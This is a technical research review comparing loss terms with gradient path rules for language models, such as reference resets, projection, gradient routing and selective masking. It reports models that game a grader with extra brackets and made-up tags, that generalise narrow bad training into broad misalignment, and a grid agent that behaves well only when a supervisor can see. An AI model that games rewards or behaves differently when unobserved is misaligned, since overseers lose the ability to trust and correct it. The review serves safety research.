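They prove a version of this for policies that choose actions from a continuous range with fixed random noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two answers. The argument also covers only sharp errors, so if a reward model gives high scores to a broad class of bad answers, moving to a flat region may be a mistake.

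Measurements on Pythia 1B fit the explanation. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the parameters, also fell. The reward model's error on the current answers fell too, so the next stage began with a more accurate reward. Longer stages, which leave more time for this, generally gave better results.

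These measurements don't establish the cause. A gradient normally shrinks as training approaches an optimum, whether or not the region is flat. The separate fall in sharpness is better evidence of flatness. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the drift towards flat regions to the extra term in gradient descent's modified loss, but they trained with Adam. In Cattaneo and colleagues' analysis of full-dataset training, Adam's extra term has the opposite sign at those settings.

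A comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, gives the explanation some indirect support. Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no reward model whose score could have sharp peaks to avoid.

### The path effect rewritten as a penalty

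If flatness is what helps, a designer can ask for it in the objective. Ackermann and colleagues therefore dropped the KL penalty and maximised

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is now the average reward alone and γ is a fixed coefficient. The added term has the same form as the one in gradient descent's modified loss, but the designer chooses its strength directly. To estimate its effect, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how the slope is changing. The second calculation added about 0.09 seconds to each update in one experiment, in which generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

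On the instruction-following task, this penalty had the highest win rate at every size:

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

When the whole procedure was repeated twice more at 1.5 billion parameters, the gradient-norm penalty beat the KL penalty both times, but resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

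The difference was larger when another language model graded answers to school maths problems. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. It reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the gradient-norm penalty. A smaller model in the same experiment learned to get undeserved marks from the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags.

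These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Researchers first saw the benefit in a path rule, and nothing in the formula for the optimum suggested it. Explaining the benefit then led them to a function of the parameters that they could write down before training, as the first view requires. But a designer who knew only the objective with the KL penalty would have had little reason to add that function.

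It is less clear that the new objective reproduces the effect of resets. In side experiments on the summarisation task, Pythia 1B scored at most 58.4 per cent with the gradient-norm penalty, compared with 78.1 per cent with resets in the main experiment. The side experiments compared ways of implementing the penalty, so their settings may differ from those of the main experiment. Still, no experiment shows the explicit penalty matching the large gain from resets that motivated it.

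The updates also don't follow the written objective exactly. The second gradient should use fresh answers from the slightly altered model, or reweight the old ones to correct for the change. Ackermann and colleagues reused the old answers without reweighting. In the side experiments this shortcut reached 58.4 per cent, against 54.6 with reweighting and 53.0 with fresh answers, each at its best value of γ. The researchers attribute the poor result with fresh answers to extra noise. The rule that worked best therefore only approximates the objective's gradient, and part of its success may come from the approximation.

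### What unfinished runs can show

The formula for resets describes the result of fully optimising each stage, which none of these runs did, so the gap between resets and weaker penalties doesn't contradict it. The gap shows that two runs can have nearly the same theoretical optimum and similar reward-model scores, yet differ in true reward when a developer would stop training.

Two policies can score equally on the penalised objective J and still differ. By the identity behind the optimum, a policy's shortfall in J is β times its KL divergence from p\*. Many policies can have the same nonzero divergence from p\*, just as many places lie 10 miles from a city, so the shortfall identifies a policy uniquely only when it is zero.

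The experiments also can't rule out that some fixed objective would have matched the resets. They tested KL penalties of different strengths towards the original model, which is a small family of objectives. The gradient-norm penalty is outside that family, and other functions might do better still.

The advantage of resets may not last with more training. Each completed stage weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, so with enough stages the optimum consists only of the answers that the reward model scores highest, including any it scores highly by mistake. In the nonsense example, the model was better after the fifth stage than at the start, but very bad after the tenth. A designer who uses resets therefore has to decide when to stop, using some measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

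## Experiments that set path rules against added loss terms

The experiment with reference resets compared two routes towards nearly the same optimum. For a designer, the more practical question is whether a path rule works better than the best loss term for the same job. A fair test would give both methods the same data and include the objective closest to the path rule. Few experiments so far have met both conditions.

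Many of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, it may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday lifestyle question.

### Projection against a KL penalty

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to teach a model something narrow without side effects. Each method could use a small set of alignment data, meaning examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter the size of the training data. Four of the methods change the loss or the data:

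- mixing the alignment data into training, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original on the alignment data
- a penalty on changes in the network's internal activity on the alignment data
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers

The other three restrict how the weights move. Gradient projection is gradient surgery that protects the alignment loss. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA restrict low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of the full network.

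In the first test, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, with about 300 alignment examples. The goal was for the model to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well everywhere else. This stood in for any behaviour that a developer wants in only one context. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Mixing in the alignment data slightly lowered general alignment, while giving that data extra weight raised alignment but worsened performance on the task. Results varied little between runs.

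In the second test, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters learned to find greatest common divisors. Some training examples showed a user proposing an answer and the assistant confirming it. The proposed answers were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection best combined mathematical skill and honesty, and the KL penalty and the internal-activity penalty were also promising. But the error bars over six training seeds were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

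In small steps, projection holds the alignment loss at its starting value, so its known equivalent is the task loss plus a penalty on any rise in the alignment loss above that value. Azarbal and colleagues did not test this objective. Mixing is a poor substitute because it rewards the model for lowering the alignment loss further, and the models overfitted to the few examples they had. The KL penalty is closer, since it starts at zero and gives no reward for moving. This may be why projection and the KL penalty both did better than mixing.

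The KL penalty is also closely related to mixing, as a commenter on the study pointed out. If P₀ is the original model and P the trained one, then

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = (average of −log P(y) over answers y drawn from P₀) − (a constant)

The average on the right is the ordinary training loss on answers that the original model wrote. Mixing in enough fresh samples of these answers would therefore give the same gradient as this form of the KL penalty. The commenter was surprised that the two methods differed so much in the experiment. The source and number of answers in the alignment data may matter more than whether the designer calls the method a penalty.

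The subject of the alignment data mattered too. In the sycophancy test, only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about them. Neither a path rule that protects a measured loss nor a penalty on that loss protects behaviour that the data don't cover.

### Where the penalty applies

How well a KL penalty competes with a path rule depends on the prompts it covers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the penalty on the harmful training data, so it opposed the changes that training on those data would produce. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers to 24 general questions and to questions on the training subject.

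The table shows averages across the four datasets for the smaller model. A high figure in the last column means the model learned the narrow task.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers on the training subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on internal changes | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 |
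| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| Random good examples mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| Selected good examples mixed in | 1.0 | 36.3 |

Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the network's internal activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward producing it, and removes the direction afterwards. Inoculation prompting similarly adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts. Both change the loss as a function of the parameters, because they apply the ordinary loss to an altered network or prompt.

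The most successful method overall added only 5 per cent more data. Kaczér and colleagues scored ordinary good answers by how much less probability deliberately misaligned models gave them than an aligned model did. They mixed the highest-scoring answers into the training data, leaving out refusals, which had made models incoherent. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

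The KL penalty did badly on arithmetic puzzles that swapped the meanings of the operators. The penalised model got at most 1 per cent right on the three altered levels, compared with 30 to 38 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data, where the model scored 44.6 per cent with it and 41.6 per cent without it. Preventive steering was harmless in ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks. But in reinforcement learning on school maths, it stopped a smaller model from improving on its original 66 per cent, while the same model reached 91 per cent without it.

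The main comparison includes neither projection nor masking, so it can't show whether a path rule would do better. It does show that modified objectives can be strong baselines. A path rule that beats randomly mixed data, or a KL penalty on the wrong prompts, may still do worse than the best objective.

### The same directions in the gradient and in the network

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closer to a matched test, because it removed the same set of internal directions in two different places. Projecting them out of the weight gradient hardly changed the rate of misalignment, while removing them from the network's activity during training reduced it to zero. Removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent, so the effect depended on which directions were removed. A further check indicated that the method was not simply damaging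 the model's general behaviour as an assistant.

If the directions are fixed in advance, removing them from the network's activity means training an altered network on a fixed loss. In this comparison, only the changed loss worked. But the path rule was weak, because it blocked certain weight changes while leaving other weights free to produce the same activity.

A penalty on internal activity can also stop working over time. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies features that cause emergent misalignment and compares their activity with that in a frozen copy of the original model. Like the earlier penalties that start at a limit, this one applies only when training pushes a feature beyond its original level in the harmful direction. With prolonged training, misalignment can return even with the penalty in place. Training may bypass the blocked features, as it did in the pirate-slang example.

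Another path rule confines the update to chosen directions instead of removing bad ones. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that learned to exploit the reward than in clean runs, so they kept gradients within a subspace taken from clean training. On mathematical reasoning, this delayed reward exploitation and preserved more of the model's performance.

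If the subspace stays fixed and the optimizer is plain gradient descent, this rule is exactly equivalent to training on a reparameterized loss. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the subspace, and write the parameters as θ₀ + Uz, where θ₀ is the starting point. Gradient descent on the ordinary loss with respect to z changes θ by −ηUUᵀ∇L, which is the projected update, so the two runs match at every step. Restricting which parameters the model can reach therefore gives the same benefit, although the designer still needs a clean run to find the subspace.

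### What happens when a restriction ends

Early stopping can prevent emergent misalignment without any alignment data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases stopping early avoided the problem completely and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. The exception was medical data, where misalignment emerged early and could not be separated from learning the task.

Early stopping can choose only among points on the original path, so if the narrow and broad behaviours develop together along it, no stopping time separates them. A penalty can move the run to a different path. On Kaczér and colleagues' medical data, the KL penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8 to 1.6 per cent, while misaligned medical answers fell only from 51.7 to 35.8 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different set-ups, but it fits the earlier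 result that early stopping and a penalty can trace different curves.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a separation lasts. They used a KL term to produce a model that was misaligned only on its training subject, then continued training without the term. The model returned to general misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, the general solution needs smaller parameter changes and is more stable than the narrow one, and even a little training without the KL term spread the misalignment.

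The round bowl from the earlier sections shows why this can happen. If *a* is limited to at most 1, training ends at (1, 4). The loss still has a slope there, so if the designer removes the limit and continues training, the run goes to (3, 4), where it would have ended without the limit. This happens whether a projection or a penalty enforced the limit.

A temporary restriction can have a lasting effect if the loss has more than one minimum. The loss (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and gradient flow from 0.1 goes to 1. If a temporary rule moves the run to −0.1 and keeps x from rising above that, the run goes to −1 instead and stays there when the rule ends. A designer who plans to lift a restriction therefore needs evidence that later training will not undo its effect. The natural test is to continue training without the restriction, as Soligo and colleagues did. Their result is evidence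 against the idea that a narrow solution, once found, will persist without the restriction.

Tests of this kind need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### Protecting abilities during safety training

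Safety training can have side effects, such as making a model worse at following instructions. Sun and colleagues designed their projection method to prevent this. They compute gradients on two reference sets, one with 200 examples of helpful answers and the other with 200 examples of truthful answers, and remove both gradient directions from each safety update. This keeps the losses on both sets roughly constant.

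The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 safety examples. The table shows Qwen's scores after fine-tuning followed by DPO, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 |
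| Weights averaged with the original model's | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

Projection kept the safety gains and most of the original abilities, while mixing in general data lost much of the safety gain. In the timing test, fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither.

The summary score makes projection's advantage look broader than it is. It averages the percentage changes from the original model over ten tests, and projection raised it from 34.0 to 42.7. About 7.5 points of that gain come from the factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent. The original model scored only 3.3 per cent on those questions, so a gain of 2.5 points counts as 75 per cent. The 12-point gain in following instructions is better evidence of an advantage.

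The baselines also leave out the objective closest to Sun and colleagues' rule, a penalty on any rise in the two reference losses. They criticise KL penalties as soft constraints that don't remove the harmful part of an update, but they don't compare their method with a KL penalty on the reference examples. DPO does discourage movement away from its starting model, but only on the safety prompts. In one setting they added an older projection method and a rival safety method, and both had lower summary scores. The experiments show that projection can beat mixed data, averaged weights and low-rank adapters, but not that it beats a well-chosen penalty.

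A designer can also combine a path rule with an added loss term. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the KL divergence from the original model as the alignment loss in gradient surgery. It argues that the full set of output probabilities carries more information about safety than a single example of a refusal for the model to imitate.

At the start of training, the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the combination leaves the first task update unchanged. As an example, the round bowl can serve as the task loss and ½(a² + b²) as a stand-in for the divergence, with training starting at (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step goes to (0.3, 0.4), where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Projection then cancels every later step, and the run stops 0.5 from the origin. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stops at 0.05. Unless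 something else in the method intervenes, the learning rate therefore sets the limit on the divergence, whereas a penalty coefficient or a stated level would at least make that choice explicit.

### Gradient routing in a larger model

Projection usually keeps a measurable loss from increasing. Gradient routing instead uses masks to control which parts of a model learn something, and training with these masks generally has no single objective.

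In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and tried to isolate its knowledge of viruses. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The test then had four steps:

1. They deleted the 80 neurons in each layer. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages.
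2. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary pages for 32 steps to repair the general damage.
3. They retrained it for 20 steps on two of the hazardous-biology texts, to see how easily the knowledge came back.
4. They took the lowest loss during this retraining. It was still 0.182 above the original on hazardous biology, against 0.032 on ordinary pages.

A rise of 0.182 means that the model assigns the correct next token about 17 per cent less probability on average, compared with 3 per cent less for ordinary pages. Leaving the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. However, deletion initially damaged performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, and using two documents is a very mild attempt to restore the knowledge. The reported test also did not include a comparison with a model trained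 on filtered data, so it shows that routing can work at this size but not that it works better than a modified objective.

### Incomplete labels

The forest-story experiment compared gradient routing with filtering, using a model with 28 million parameters and data in which a fifth of the stories were forest stories. Filtering leaves the labelled stories out of training, so its objective is simply the ordinary loss on the remaining data. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse on other stories, in proportion to how much data it routed.

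Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories first creates features for forests in the designated neurons. When the network then trains on an unlabelled forest story, those neurons already help predict it, so the error is smaller and the rest of the network has less to learn.

Another baseline supports this explanation. It gave each layer one set of neurons for forest stories and another for everything else, with only one set active at a time. This is ordinary training on a network with a different structure, so the loss is fixed. Deleting the forest neurons removed the knowledge only when every forest story had a label. Unlabelled forest stories trained the general neurons while the forest neurons were switched off, so the forest neurons could not absorb any of that knowledge.

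A reinforcement learning test on a five-by-five grid uses the same idea. An agent should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the supervisor can see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent can tell which episodes those are. An ordinary reward that penalised reaching a ghost only when the supervisor could see taught the agent to avoid ghosts in those episodes and to seek nearby ones in the rest. Gradient routing sent the updates from labelled episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, and the finished agent used only the diamond module. With labels for 5 per cent of squares, this agent did about as well as the baselines with six times as many.

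Cloud and colleagues say that no reward function can specify the desired behaviour here, but this is true only of rewards limited to what the supervisor can see. With full information a suitable reward is easy to write, and they used one to score the agents. Their method also adds a training target, by training a gating network to select the correct module, and switches off a module after training. The experiment shows an advantage over rewards and filters that use the same labels, but it doesn't separate the effect of the masks from the effects of the gating target and the module's removal.

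### Selective masking against filtered data

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a revised method, selective gradient masking, more thoroughly against filtering. It divides the parameters into a small group θ_F for the knowledge to remove and a large group θ_R for everything else, and treats three kinds of data differently:

- Data labelled for removal run through the whole network but update only θ_F.
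- Data confidently labelled as harmless run with θ_F switched off, so θ_R learns to work alone.
- All other data train the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero. The rule for harmless data is an ordinary loss on a smaller network. Training would minimise the sum of the three losses if there were no mask on labelled data. Because of the mask, the method, like gradient routing, generally has no single objective.

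Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it the remaining parameters learned. When 20 per cent was unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but the model ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. If the labelled Spanish had been filtered out instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leakage from unlabelled Spanish also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

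They checked the absorption explanation directly by measuring gradients without masks, and found that Spanish text still mostly updated the designated parameters.

The second test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The aim was to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. An existing classifier supplied the labels. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking reduced performance on biology more than either filter did. Masking needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance.

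The advantage was much smaller when Shilov and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

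Masking took seven times as long to undo as RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representation of a subject. Masking only tied with the strict filter, but it kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

This is the best evidence that a path rule can beat an obvious objective, because the baselines included two versions of that objective and the labels had realistic errors. But the main comparison lacks a run that keeps the division of parameters, the switching-off and the final deletion but drops only the gradient mask. Such a run would have a fixed loss and show how much the path rule contributes. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the tests measured loss on text rather than dangerous abilities.

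### A loss term that opposes the knowledge

Besides leaving data out, an objective can directly suppress knowledge. *DETER* (2026) adds a pretraining signal that works against medical knowledge. In a 113-million-parameter model, this signal made the knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, and combining it with filtering gave a much better trade-off with general performance. *DETER* suggests that a larger model might have the capacity to satisfy both the ordinary loss and the opposing one, and so keep the knowledge despite the suppression.

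At the largest size tested, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the loss of an unfiltered one, and a model with suppression needed 2.09 million. Suppression took about 21 times as many tokens to undo as filtering, whereas selective masking only tied with the strict filter in its own test. The subjects, models and fine-tuning methods differ, so these results do not show that suppression is better than masking. But filtering is no longer the strongest objective for a path rule to beat. Undoing suppression still took only 0.01 per cent as many tokens as pretraining.

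### Routing as a cheaper way to filter

Newer work on routing often aims to match models trained on filtered data instead of surpassing them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules to each layer of a network, one for each restricted subject. The label on each batch determines which modules are active and which parameters the batch updates. A developer could then switch on the virology modules for a vetted laboratory and leave them off for everyone else.

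Anthropic describes the same method as a way to approximate several models trained on differently filtered data with a single training run. The filtered objectives define the result the designer wants, and the path rule is a cheaper way to get near it. This supports the first view about what the outcome should be, and the third about what it takes to reach it, because training a separate frontier model for every combination of subjects would cost far too much.

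*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masks to an already trained model made of many "expert" subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. General text updates only the original experts and never passes through the removable ones. The paper argues that hazardous knowledge already in the original experts is then no longer reinforced and decays. Unlike training a module on new data, this method relies on later updates to erase something the model has already learned.

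*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea from the small grid to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It routes updates into removable adapters on a frozen model, using monitors that consistently miss some kinds of bad behaviour. A penalty triggered by such a monitor leaves the full reward in place for every exploit the monitor misses. Routing may also remove those exploits, but only if they rely on the same features as the ones the monitor detects. If an exploit uses a separate mechanism, its updates can end up in the part of the model that the developer keeps.
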